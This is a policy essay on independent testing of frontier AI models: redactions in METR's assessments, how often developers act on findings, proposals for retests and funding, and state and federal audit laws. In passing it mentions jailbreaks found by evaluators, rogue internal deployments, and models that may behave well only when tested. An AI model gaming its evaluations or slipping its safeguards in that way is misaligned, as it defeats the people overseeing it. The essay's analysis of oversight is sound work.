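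METR was confident that faster growth in computing did not explain the change. Its subjective estimate was that help from AI accounted for roughly 80 per cent of the current acceleration, but it thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. One employee told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the details could help other developers speed up. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they concealed. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety framework, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them as protecting commercially sensitive details. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be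 ideal".

An assessment of a developer's internal systems doesn't always have to conceal so much. METR assessed possible rogue deployments at four companies in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, and stated that the redacted information was not important to its conclusions except where it said otherwise. Evidence about rogue deployments is probably worth less to a competitor than a detailed account of how to speed up research.

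### What a reader can still infer

Readers can follow the benchmark analysis and see how much it depends on its assumptions. METR's overall range, from about 1.3 to 3, is only slightly narrower than the range of 1.1 to 2.9 from the published analyses. The two ranges measure slightly different uncertainties, but the comparison suggests that the secret evidence did little to narrow down the size of the acceleration. It may have given METR a better reason to choose a figure near the middle.

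The redacted evidence probably matters more for judging the cause. Readers can't see some of what METR used to weigh AI's contribution against other explanations. METR said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic's own staff disagreed on the answer. The 80 per cent figure is therefore best treated as an informed opinion, and a second evaluator might reach a noticeably different number from the same evidence.

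METR was able to report one finding that readers could understand with little confidential evidence. According to Brinsa, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI in its public August risk report as significant but below a factor of two. In the private version, the central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

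Anthropic's public statement was slightly firmer than the private version, though not false, and only someone who had read both could have pointed that out. Comparing public claims with private ones is a good task for an evaluator who expects heavy redactions, because the result can be informative even when the underlying evidence stays secret.

Anthropic also let METR disagree with it in public. In a companion review, METR said it was plausible that the company's models had already crossed an early-warning threshold. This is some evidence that Anthropic redacted material to protect secrets rather than its reputation, but readers can't tell whether that material would have made the disagreement look worse.

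Evaluators could tell readers more without publishing the secrets. A second evaluator could examine the same files and publish its own conclusion before seeing METR's. Redactions could expire, say after a year, unless the developer explained why a detail was still sensitive. Evaluators could also publish rounded figures or ranges, though a determined competitor might learn something from those.

Evaluators also have to write the main finding carefully, because people will repeat it without the qualifications. AP (2026), summarising METR's result, said that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR's estimate covered only progress on well-specified tasks and used a longer period for comparison. Most of the evidence was redacted, so a reader who noticed the difference would have had little else to check.

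### Do companies act on findings?

A published finding can be accurate and still have no effect. In a November 2026 Belfer Center study, Stephen Casper and three colleagues collected 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026. They identified 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models.

Many of those findings gave a company nothing to fix. The researchers classified 211 as adverse results about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible safety hazard under the developers' own public safety frameworks. Of these, 179 met the researchers' preset criteria for significant risk. The researchers then looked for a specific and proportionate response to each one, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. A response counted only if the company had documented it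 publicly and explicitly attributed it to the finding.

The researchers found no such response to 154 of the 179 findings, or 86 per cent. Governments did little better. The researchers found some uptake in policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but binding action in only one case.

These numbers do not show that companies ignored 86 per cent of serious findings, because a company may fix a flaw without announcing it, particularly if a description of the fix would help attackers. It may also include the fix in its next model without crediting the outsider, or have already found the same flaw itself. If companies had quietly fixed half of the 154, they would have acted on 102 of the 179 findings, or 57 per cent, and the study's result would have been the same.

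The sample probably also misses many of the cases in which companies are most likely to act. When an evaluator reports a problem privately before release, the developer can fix it while the model is still easy to change, and the finding may never be published. A company may also publicly announce a fix that didn't work. The study's 14 per cent is therefore a rough lower limit on how often companies responded, and doesn't measure how often they solved the problem.

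According to a commentary from the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), AISI tested GPT-5 in 2025 and found over a dozen flaws through which users could have developed biological weapons, all of which OpenAI had fixed by the launch. The commentary may overstate the danger, and it doesn't explain how anyone confirmed the fixes. But if the account is right, outside testing improved a major model before its public release, even though AISI can't impose decisions on companies.

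Under the Belfer Center's definition, those fixes would count only if OpenAI had described them publicly and credited AISI's findings. Anthropic likewise writes that feedback from AISI and CAISI helps it improve its security measures. Developers benefit from saying this, but there is no particular reason to think it is false.

An evaluator can also find fault with a company's reasoning rather than its model. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on automated research and judged that it did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other things, METR thought a staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, framing and the way it divided the possible answers. A company could respond to such criticism with a better argument, which would be useful but would probably not count as a mitigation in the Belfer Center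 study.

The study's main lesson is that a customer or legislator who reads about a serious flaw usually can't find out whether anyone fixed it. Companies therefore get little credit for fixing their flaws and attract little attention when they ignore them.

### A procedure for responding

Casper and his colleagues compared AI evaluation with oversight of food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. They concluded that formal mechanisms for response, repair, verification and follow-up could make AI companies respond more consistently. Developers and evaluators could write most of these mechanisms into their contracts now.

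Suppose an evaluator testing a finished product two weeks before its planned launch finds a jailbreak that gets dangerous help with a virus in 20 out of 100 attempts. The time limits in this table are only illustrative, but they would fit into the ten remaining working days.

| Step | What happens | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | The evaluator sends the developer a numbered, written finding | 1 working day |
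| Reply | The developer accepts the finding, disputes it, or gives reasons for accepting the risk | 2 working days |
| Fix | The developer changes the model, adds a safeguard or restricts access | 5 working days |
| Retest | The evaluator repeats the attack and tries new versions of it | 2 working days |
| Publication | The evaluator publishes the finding, the reply and the retest result | At launch, with dangerous details held back |
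| Delay | The launch waits if the problem remains | Until a fix works or someone with authority accepts the risk |

The notice should give the exact version of the model, the steps to reproduce the problem, how often it occurs, and which of the developer's safety claims it contradicts. The evaluator should send it as soon as it has confirmed the finding, since waiting for the final report could use up most of the time for a fix. The notice should go to someone who can stop the launch as well as to the engineers. If each finding has a number, the developer can cite that number when it announces a fix. That would solve much of the attribution problem in the Belfer Center study without revealing how the attack works.

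The reply deadline keeps a developer from rejecting a finding by not answering. If the developer disputes the finding, a second evaluator can follow the written steps and report whether it gets the same result. If the developer has a good reason to accept a risk, for example that the same information is already in textbooks, it should give that reason in writing so that others can judge it.

The fix can be temporary. Training a safer model may take weeks, but a developer can often add a filter or withhold a feature from new customers much sooner. Because a quick fix may block only the prompts in the notice, the evaluator should keep some versions of the attack private and use them to test the fix.

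**The retest** needs a standard that both sides agree on before anyone sees the result. If 100 new attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 3 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. An attacker who made 50 independent attempts against a model with that rate would have a 78 per cent chance of getting through at least once. If 300 attempts all fail, the upper limit falls to 1 per cent and the attacker's chance to about 40 per cent. For a flaw as serious as this one, 100 attempts would be too few. The evaluator should also repeat some of its earlier tests, in case the fix has weakened something else.

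The evaluator should publish its findings whether or not the developer has finished fixing the flaws. It could briefly report that it found a serious flaw in the biological safeguards, that the developer added a filter, and that the model then passed a retest. If the flaw remains, the evaluator can disclose that it exists but withhold the method for exploiting it. Even a heavily redacted record like this would have let readers of the CEPA commentary check what happened with GPT-5.

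### Who should be able to delay a release

The developer's leadership usually has this power now. It knows the product best and can act within hours, but the company loses money and customers when a launch slips. A board committee is somewhat more independent, though its members may rely on the executives for information. A developer could strengthen either arrangement by promising in its safety framework not to launch while a serious finding is unresolved, but it could still change the framework later.

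Giving the decision to the evaluator would remove the conflict over profits but cause other problems. Evaluators make mistakes. If an evaluator ran 20 independent tests on a harmless model, each with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 64 per cent. A rule that delayed the launch after any failed test would hold up most harmless models. An evaluator also has little expertise in weighing a model's benefits against its dangers, and does not bear the consequences of a delay. A developer that feared a delay might share as little as possible and argue over every request. METR welcomed the chance to try out methods on GPT-5.6 Sol without the friction of formal oversight.

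If the evaluator's power came only from a contract, a developer could decline to renew it after the first unwelcome delay, so the evaluator would also be open to the objection Gyges raised about METR.

A government can make its decisions binding, and the public can hold it responsible for them, at least in principle. But it may act too slowly, or for political reasons unrelated to safety, and it would need legal authority that AISI, for example, does not have. Anthropic aims to have a proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments could support embedded evaluators. Such support could make evaluators more secure without giving anyone the power to stop a launch.

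It is probably best for the evaluator to decide whether a problem remains and for a public authority to decide whether to release the model anyway. The evaluator should have the power to pause the launch for a short fixed period, perhaps ten working days, but only for a severe finding that a second team has reproduced. That is long enough for the fix and the retest in the example. The authority would have to approve any longer delay and publish its reasons.

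Until a government takes on that role, the developer's board safety committee could make the decision under a contract. This arrangement would be weaker because the committee belongs to the company it would be restraining. But if the committee approved a launch despite an unresolved serious finding, the evaluator could publish the finding's number and the committee's reasons on the day of release, so customers would know about the problem before they started using the model.

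## Who should run the testing body and who should pay

An evaluator with the power to pause a launch will eventually anger a developer or a minister, so it matters who employs its staff and who can cut off its money. The four main designs are a government institute, a non-profit, commercial assessors that compete for work, and a central body that collects the money and assigns an evaluator to each model.

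Whoever runs the testing body would need expert staff, speed, secure funding, and independence from both developers and politicians. Some of the staff would also need security clearance, because judging whether a model's answer would help someone build a biological weapon may require comparing it with classified information.

### AISI, a government institute

Britain's AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It says it has £66 million a year in funding, more than 100 technical staff and priority access to over £1.5 billion of public computing. According to CEPA, it had evaluated more than 30 frontier models by August 2026.

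Herbie Bradley, who helped set up the institute, credits its success to early political support, freedom to operate, money and talented people. Hiring from Google DeepMind and other leading laboratories also helped developers to trust the institute. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, point out that it attracts such people despite paying less than the private sector.

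AISI can also work with secret information because it is part of the state. CEPA notes that national institutes have security information that developers lack, and a recent interim director of AISI had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. AISI can be fast, too. It published results for Claude Mythos Preview within a week of the announcement, although it had tested a weaker checkpoint than the one in use.

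AISI's income looks safe for now. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the latest Budget gave another £500 million to a group of projects that includes testing frontier AI, AI-powered cyber defence and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. The announcement gives no figure for AISI's share, though, and testing is getting more expensive. AISI warned in July that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026).

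AISI takes no money from developers, but it is close to ministers. Jade Leung, who once led OpenAI's governance team, has been both AISI's chief technology officer and the Prime Minister's AI adviser. In September she became AISI's vice-chair and security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). On 30 November the Prime Minister called for international limits on AI and asked AISI to publish its letter briefing him on the risks that same afternoon. There is no reason to doubt what AISI wrote, but an institute this close to the Prime Minister may find it harder to publish a warning he would rather keep quiet.

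Cavanaugh and Camilleri also want AISI to help British companies that test and certify AI grow into a large industry, which the British government thinks could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030. They argue that no other public body is better placed to do this. That may be true, but many of these companies would earn their fees from the developers whose models AISI tests. If ministers start to judge AISI by how much business British assessors win, AISI will have a reason to avoid upsetting those developers. A different agency should probably support the industry, even if it does so less well.

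### The American request of September 2026

AISI has no legal right to see a model, so it relies on the goodwill of developers and, as it found in September 2026, of the American government.

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until American agencies had tested them. A senior official said the aim was to secure American systems before partners got the models, and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model, "because they're American companies" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI.

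The administration has since reversed the request, according to a Telegraph report of 11 October cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri count 17 days without access, which is the time between the two newspaper reports. That is longer than the ten business days METR had for its whole test of Mythos 5.1. Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, so AISI had been without that model for at least 40 days by the reversal.

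In this case METR had better access than AISI, which Bloomberg calls the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world. As recently as August, Bradley had described AISI's partnership with the American government as "very robust".

The American reason had some merit, since a government that learns of a powerful new hacking tool will want to repair its own systems before the tool spreads. But giving a model to a few testers in an allied government is very different from releasing it, and the delay left everyone without a second opinion. About ten other countries have set up institutes like AISI, and any of them could face the same delay because the leading closed models come from American companies.

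### CAISI

An institute in the developers' home country does not have this problem. CAISI, which is part of the US Department of Commerce, tests frontier models alongside the classified process that the government set up in June. But it is at least as exposed to politics as AISI. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), the department planned in April to make Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, CAISI's director, then changed its mind while he was going through the joining process. It chose Chris Fall, who had run the Department of Energy's Office of Science, instead.

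Fall may have been the better choice, and an administration is entitled to pick its own officials. But a department that can drop a director in his first days can probably replace one who delays a popular product.

The American government has also been secretive about its testing rules. It finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August but had not released it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

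### What went wrong with GPT-5.5

The same issue of Transformer criticised how government testing had worked for GPT-5.5. Before the release, AISI's experts took six hours to find a universal jailbreak, one that works on almost any request. OpenAI changed the safeguards and said its own outside red teams had confirmed that the final version blocked every serious hacking jailbreak they had verified. AISI could not properly test that version. Transformer's editor, Shakeel Hashim, wrote that the public had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release.

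He was right about the gap in the evidence, but it had little to do with AISI being a government body. AISI quickly found the flaw but lacked the time or access to check the repair. A non-profit or a consulting firm would have had the same problem without a right to retest. An agreement that guaranteed a retest would have helped more than a different evaluator.

False assurance is a bigger danger with a government tester, because many customers will assume the government approved any model it tested. AISI's refusal to certify models gives limited protection, because few customers will read its report.

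### METR, a non-profit

METR takes no payment for its evaluations and raises money from donors, though OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and other companies have given it access and tokens. In late 2025 it said that each of its three main lines of work could use about $5 million in 2026. The total, about $15 million, is a small fraction of AISI's budget.

Free tokens can be worth a lot. Suppose an evaluator gives a model 100 million tokens per run, the limit AISI used for hacking tests. At an assumed price of $5 per million tokens, a test with 299 runs would use about $150,000 of tokens. Looking for a behaviour that appears in one run in a thousand would take 2,995 runs and use $1.5 million of tokens, a tenth of the $15 million METR was hoping to raise.

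A developer could put pressure on an evaluator that accepts no fees by giving it fewer free tokens, and nobody outside would notice. It would be safer for the access agreement to guarantee a fixed number of free tokens for several years, whatever the evaluator finds, or for a donor to pay the normal price for tokens.

Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, call philanthropic support for evaluators unpredictable and insufficient. Donors may also have a stake in the results, for example if they own shares in an AI company or have campaigned against one. A non-profit can partly address these problems by publishing its large donations and not depending on any one donor.

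Politicians have much less influence over METR than over AISI, but METR has fewer people and, like most non-profits, no obvious way to work with classified information. Its staff also share a professional community with the people they assess. One of its senior economists, for example, joined from OpenAI, where they were a data scientist. Kalkar and colleagues say the pool of qualified evaluators is small and largely overlaps with developers' staff and contractors, and worry that everyone in it has similar ideas about which risks matter. AISI and commercial firms recruit from the same pool, so changing the testing body's legal form would not fix this. Training people from other fields might, though it would take years.

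### Accenture and other commercial assessors

Kalkar and colleagues say Anthropic's September agreement with Accenture is aimed at a full-service evaluation practice, and cite it as an example of a developer commissioning and paying for its own evaluation.

A firm like Accenture could greatly increase the supply of evaluators. It can pay more than a civil service, hire quickly when demand rises, and move people between clients. Consulting firms that work for governments also already employ people with security clearance. But these advantages don't make Accenture good at testing frontier models, and it doesn't yet have a public record comparable to METR's or AISI's.

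The obvious weakness is that the developer chooses and pays the assessor. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit rating agencies to rate their securities. If one agency refused to give a security the top rating, the bank could take it to another, and investors relied on ratings that did not reflect the risk.

Shopping around for an assessor can do harm even when every assessor is honest. Suppose an unsafe model has a 20 per cent chance of passing any one assessor's tests, and that the assessors' mistakes are independent. A developer that hires five assessors and publishes only the best report has a 67 per cent chance of getting a pass. If it had to publish all five reports, readers would see four failures on average. Competition between assessors can be useful as long as the developer can't hide the results it dislikes.

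Assessors may also hope to sell the client something else. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, also earned millions in consulting fees from the company. Since 2002 American law has barred auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit. Kalkar and colleagues would apply the same principle to AI, so an evaluator could not also sell advice on fixing the problems it finds. Accenture is a consulting firm whose main business is helping clients adopt technology, including AI, so it might have to separate its evaluators from the rest of the company or give up other work that involves Anthropic.

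Accenture's size and reputation offer little reassurance. A large firm can withstand losing one client and has a reputation to protect, but both were also true of Andersen.

### A central body that assigns and pays

If the main problem is that developers choose and pay their evaluators, one solution is to put an intermediary between them. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit private auditing firms against minimum standards, help pay them with a fee from AI companies that opt in, and decide which auditor examines which company. The government would oversee the auditors but would not conduct the audits itself.

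The memo favours this over direct government testing partly because of two Supreme Court cases. *Loper Bright* ended the practice under which judges deferred to agencies' interpretations of unclear laws, and *Slaughter* concerned the president's power to dismiss the heads of independent agencies. The memo predicts that both decisions will make neutral technical oversight by agencies much harder. But the clearinghouse would itself be a federal body, so an administration that wanted to protect a favoured company could influence which auditors the clearinghouse accredits or where it sends them, without interfering in any particular audit.

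The opt-in fee is the other weak point. A developer that expects a bad report can stay out, or leave after getting one, so the companies that most need an audit may be the least likely to pay for it. The fee could still work if customers or insurers required accredited audits.

Kalkar and colleagues would make the fees compulsory. In their plan, one body decides which evaluators are qualified, and a separately governed fund collects the money and selects an evaluator for each job. A company could object to an evaluator that had a documented conflict of interest or lacked the right qualifications, but could not choose the replacement. The fund would pay the evaluator as it completed each stage of the work, and the amount would not depend on whether it found problems. The fund would also keep a reserve for retests and repeat studies, and neither the companies nor the original evaluator could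 veto them. A reserve like this might have paid for a proper retest of GPT-5.5, although the evaluator would still have needed access to the model.

The paper draws on funding arrangements in several other industries:

| Precedent | Who pays | What protects the reviewers | Weakness as a model for AI testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug reviews by the US Food and Drug Administration | Drug companies, through fees under a 1992 law | A public agency makes the decision | Needs a law and an expert agency |
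| The US board that oversees company auditors (PCAOB) | Public companies and brokers, through compulsory fees | Companies can't refuse to pay | It checks auditors but does not assign them |
| "Skilled person" reviews for Britain's Financial Conduct Authority | The firm under review | The regulator can appoint the reviewer | Usually starts after a concern has arisen |
| Meta's Oversight Board | Meta, which first put in $130 million for six years | An irrevocable trust holds the money | Needs Meta to keep topping it up |
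| The International Accord on safety in garment factories | Clothing brands, on a sliding scale | Many brands share the cost | Brands join voluntarily |
| The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution | The US government and vehicle makers | Separate committees oversee and review the research | Needs some public money |

None of these is a complete precedent. American companies still choose their own auditors, so an AI fund that assigned evaluators would go further than the PCAOB. Drug review comes closest to separating payment from control, because a company that pays the fee has no say in who reviews its trial results.

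Kalkar and colleagues want evaluators to bid for each job by submitting a detailed plan. This would be fair, but a bidding round could take longer than the test itself. The fund could instead run one competition every two or three years, sign standing contracts with several evaluators, and assign the next suitable team when a model arrives. It could also send two teams to the most important models, which would reduce the damage if one team was a bad choice.

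Sam Altman of OpenAI has called for a US-led forum to set standards, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has voiced support for an American standards body, according to CEPA. Common standards would make different evaluators' results easier to compare, but they would not settle who runs the tests or who pays. A standards body would also need strong members from outside the industry, because a developer that helps write the test can leave out whatever its models do badly. Bradley doubts that any single outside evaluator could set standards for the whole world.

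### Boiler inspectors and bank examiners

Supporters of outside testing often compare it with older kinds of inspection. Koivula and Tlaie, for example, want AI companies to create something like TÜV, the group of German inspection companies, before a disaster forces them to. In 1865 a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery, killing one person and injuring several others. More than 20 entrepreneurs then founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. It became the first TÜV, and its successors now inspect cars and certify medical devices.

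The boiler inspectors had several advantages over AI testers. A qualified technician could have spotted the fault at the brewery, whereas an AI tester often can't tell a safe model from one that behaves well only during tests. An owner who neglected a boiler also risked losing his own building, but much of the harm from a dangerous AI model would fall on people who had never dealt with the developer, so developers have less reason to pay for strict inspectors. The association also insured the boilers it inspected, so it stood to lose money if it missed a fault.

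Insurers could in principle give AI developers a similar incentive by charging less to insure models that pass good tests. Koivula and Tlaie acknowledge that this would be difficult because the risks from AI may be systemic and global. One flaw in a popular model could cause losses at thousands of companies on the same day, and an insurer can't spread that risk as it can the risk of separate boilers failing.

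The comparison works better for the parts of AI safety that can be checked against a list. An inspector can verify that a developer keeps its model weights on secure machines, has its monitoring software switched on, and reports incidents on time. TÜV-style inspectors could probably do much of this, so the scarce specialists could test the models.

Dario Amodei compares embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, and the daily work is similar, since some supervisors spend all year inside the largest American banks. But bank examiners get their authority from the law. A bank can't choose or dismiss its examiners or refuse to show them its records, and their agency can order it to change its behaviour. National banks in the United States must also pay fees to their supervisor, so the industry funds it without any bank being its customer. An evaluator at Anthropic or OpenAI has none of these powers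 and no guaranteed income.

Bank examiners can also check a bank against fixed numbers, such as the minimum capital it must hold. AI testing has no thresholds that are as widely accepted. If an evaluator reports that a model has a time horizon of 16 hours, no rule determines whether it is too dangerous to release.

Even with their advantages, bank examiners sometimes fail. Supervisors found serious weaknesses at Silicon Valley Bank before it collapsed in 2023, but they did not make the bank fix them quickly enough. Their reports to banks are also normally confidential, so the public had little warning. Copying bank supervision would give AI evaluators more power and a steadier income, but it would not guarantee that they acted in time or warned the public.

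### The four designs compared

| | Government institute | Non-profit | Commercial assessors | Central body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Strong at AISI, despite lower pay | Strong at METR, but few people | Can grow quickly; short record so far | Depends on the evaluators it hires |
| Security clearance | Yes | Seldom | At some large firms | Can send secret work to cleared teams |
| Speed | Fast once it has the model | Fast, if staff are free | Fast with a contract in place | Slow if it invites bids for every test |
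| Independence from developers | Good on money, weak on access | Good on fees, weak on access and tokens | Poor while developers choose and pay | Good if fees are compulsory |
| Independence from politicians | Weak | Good | Fairly good | Depends on who appoints its leaders |
| Secure funding | Good until a government changes its mind | Weak | Only while clients are happy | Good if fees are compulsory |

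Each design has different weaknesses, so combining them makes more sense than picking one. A government institute should handle the tests that need classified information, mainly those on weapons and hacking. Non-profits and commercial assessors could do most of the rest, with a central fund assigning and paying them. An evaluator would then keep its income even if it displeased a developer, and a government would have to silence several organisations to suppress a finding.

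Top AI companies should be able to afford to fund the testing body. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that each company pay 0.05 per cent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. On 2025 figures, they estimate that a top company would pay roughly $10 million to $50 million, similar to what large American companies pay their auditors. Four companies paying $30 million each would raise $120 million a year, more than AISI's budget. But capital spending is a poor basis for the fee, because a developer that rents its computers may report very little of it. A fee based on total spending on computing would be harder to avoid.

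A rough calculation shows what $120 million could buy. Suppose four developers release five major models each in a year, and the fund sends two teams of ten people to test each model for four weeks. That takes 1,600 person-weeks, or about 35 full-time staff. Releases will bunch together, so the fund might need 70. At $500,000 a person for pay, offices and security, they would cost $35 million. Adding $1.5 million of tokens for each model brings the total to $65 million, which leaves $55 million for writing new tasks, paying professionals to attempt them, and repeating doubtful tests. These figures are guesses, but the fund could cover staff and tokens even if they cost 80 per cent more.

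Finding 70 qualified people would be harder than paying them, since AISI has only a little over 100 technical staff after three years of recruiting. Kalkar and colleagues propose setting aside part of the fund for training and grants to new evaluators. That spending should start before compulsory testing creates a rush to hire.

A compulsory fee needs a law. Until there is one, developers could pay several years' fees in advance into an irrevocable trust, as Meta did for its Oversight Board. A developer that disliked a finding could still refuse to pay again, but the evaluators would have time to find other funding, and customers could see which company had stopped paying.

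## Slow rules and fast releases

A compulsory fee requires a law, and so does a right to examine a model against its developer's wishes. Several American states passed laws on outside assessment in 2026, most of them about independent verification organisations (IVOs), which governments license or designate to assess AI systems against set criteria. But the two most important laws, in Illinois and California, don't require anyone to test a model before release, and their main dates are in 2028.

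### The legal calendar

| Measure | Stage in December 2026 | What it provides | Main date |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | In use, for developers that choose to sign | Outside evaluators test signatories' models | The European Commission gained enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 |
| Virginia HB 797 | Enacted in April | A study of whether IVOs would be useful | None found |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Passed in May | A pilot with up to five IVOs | None found |
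| Illinois SB 315 | Signed on 6 July | A yearly independent audit of each large developer | Audits from 1 January 2028 |
| California SB 813 | Signed on 9 September | A way for the state to designate IVOs | Criteria due by 1 January 2028 |
| Federal FRONTIER Act | Bill in committee | Assessment by a licensed IVO at least every six months | Up to a year after the first licence |

California's law sets no date for designating the first IVO, although Kalkar and colleagues give 2028 as the deadline. According to the final text on GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the state's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to write the application requirements and the criteria, and it can start choosing IVOs only after it has written them. No developer has to hire an IVO, and the criteria refer to an AI model "in operation", so the agency may well design the scheme around products already on sale.

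Earlier drafts gave developers a strong reason to take part. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) describes a version in which private bodies would certify models. In an injury lawsuit, the court would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the plaintiff showed otherwise. Legislators dropped this presumption, and under the final law an audit is relevant but not conclusive evidence. That was probably wise, given how little a passed test can prove, but it leaves developers with little to gain from hiring an IVO.

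Illinois went further and became the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The law applies to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor can see everything reasonably necessary for the audit, though the company may require the auditor to read the material on site and take no notes. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. The company must publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it.

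These are good terms, but the auditor checks whether the company has complied with the law and doesn't have to test any model. The main duty tied to each release is a transparency report. It must summarise the extent to which outside evaluators were involved, but a developer could comply by writing that none were.

An auditor could still catch a company that promised outside testing in its safety framework and then skipped it, but the promises are vague. Charnock and colleagues quote Anthropic's policy, under which outsiders evaluate models "as appropriate", and OpenAI's, which applies "when available and feasible". It would be hard to show that either company had broken its promise. The maximum penalty, $3 million for a repeat violation, is also small, at less than 0.6 per cent of a year's revenue for even the smallest company covered.

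Connecticut's pilot could provide some practical experience before the larger schemes begin. The state sets the risk standards, and the IVOs it selects assess systems against them.

The European Union comes closest to requiring outside tests. Under an appendix to its Code of Practice, companies that sign must "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations". A company is exempt if its model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or if it searched early and found nobody qualified. A permanent testing body would make the second exemption much harder to claim.

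The AI Act, the law behind the Code, also lets the European Commission evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. The Commission can demand access for those experts, which is the closest thing outside testers have to a legal right of access. But the Act applies to models on the European market, so the Commission will mostly use this power after release.

### Fifteen launches before the first audit

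The Illinois legislature passed its frontier AI bill on 29 May 2026, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* (2026). Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.8 the day before. The bill's audit requirement begins on 1 January 2028, 582 days after the vote.

In the first 190 of those days, up to 5 December, Anthropic launched version 5 of its Fable and Mythos line, then Opus 5, version 5.1, Opus 5.5 and version 5.2. That makes five launches, or one every 38 days. If the pace holds:

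582 ÷ 38 ≈ 15.3

Anthropic will have launched about 15 frontier models or pairs of models between the vote and the day the audit duty starts. OpenAI released at least three frontier models in the same 190 days and Google at least two, so at these rates the total for the three companies would be about 30.

The first published audit will probably come later still. The law requires a company to hire an auditor every year from 2028 but sets no deadline for the auditor's report. If the first report arrived at the end of 2028, Anthropic would have made about 25 launches since the vote. After that, each yearly audit would cover nine or ten launches.

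Under the law, large developers must file disclosure statements with a state agency from 1 January 2027, before audits begin in 2028. The text gives no later start date for transparency reports, although McDermott puts those in 2028 too. Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reports that legislators amended the bill to postpone a start date from 2027 to 2028. The law as a whole still takes effect on 1 January 2027, so the delay presumably applies only to particular duties, such as the audit.

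A good reason to wait was that auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", and nobody has agreed on any for frontier AI. California's criteria for IVOs might help fill the gap, but they are due the same day the Illinois duty begins, so the first Illinois auditors can't count on having them.

### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in Congress in July 2026. Its strictest rules would apply to companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* estimates that roughly five companies meet both thresholds. Each would have to retain a licensed IVO to assess its safety framework, its monitoring and its response to the risks it finds.

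Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the IVO would report at least every six months. At Anthropic's recent pace, that is about one report for every five launches. But the IVO would also have to send an extra report within seven days if it decided that a new ability or a change to a model had overturned its earlier findings. The developer would then have a week to reply, and the IVO another week to judge the reply.

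That is fast enough to affect a launch, especially since the bill also covers models a company uses only internally. The IVO could not stop a launch on its own. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the risk to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office.

The bill would also give evaluators better terms than they have negotiated for themselves. Developers would have to give the IVO timely access to unredacted records, staff and systems. If the attorney general thought a redaction was too broad, a Commerce Department official could read the original and rule on the redaction within 30 days. METR had no such appeal when Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

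The first report under the bill could take more than two years to arrive. If Congress enacted the bill on 1 March 2027, the Commerce Department would have 180 days, until 28 August, to write the licensing rules. If it took another 90 days to license the first IVO, the largest developers would have until late November 2028 to hire one. The first six-monthly report could then arrive as late as May 2029, 817 days after enactment and after about 21 more Anthropic launches.

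Even that assumes someone is ready to write the rules. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write them, a position the bill creates in a single line of its definitions. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* criticizes the bill for this.

The bill may also never pass. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. If it hasn't passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that industry has already objected to the "aggressive auditing regime" in a June draft.

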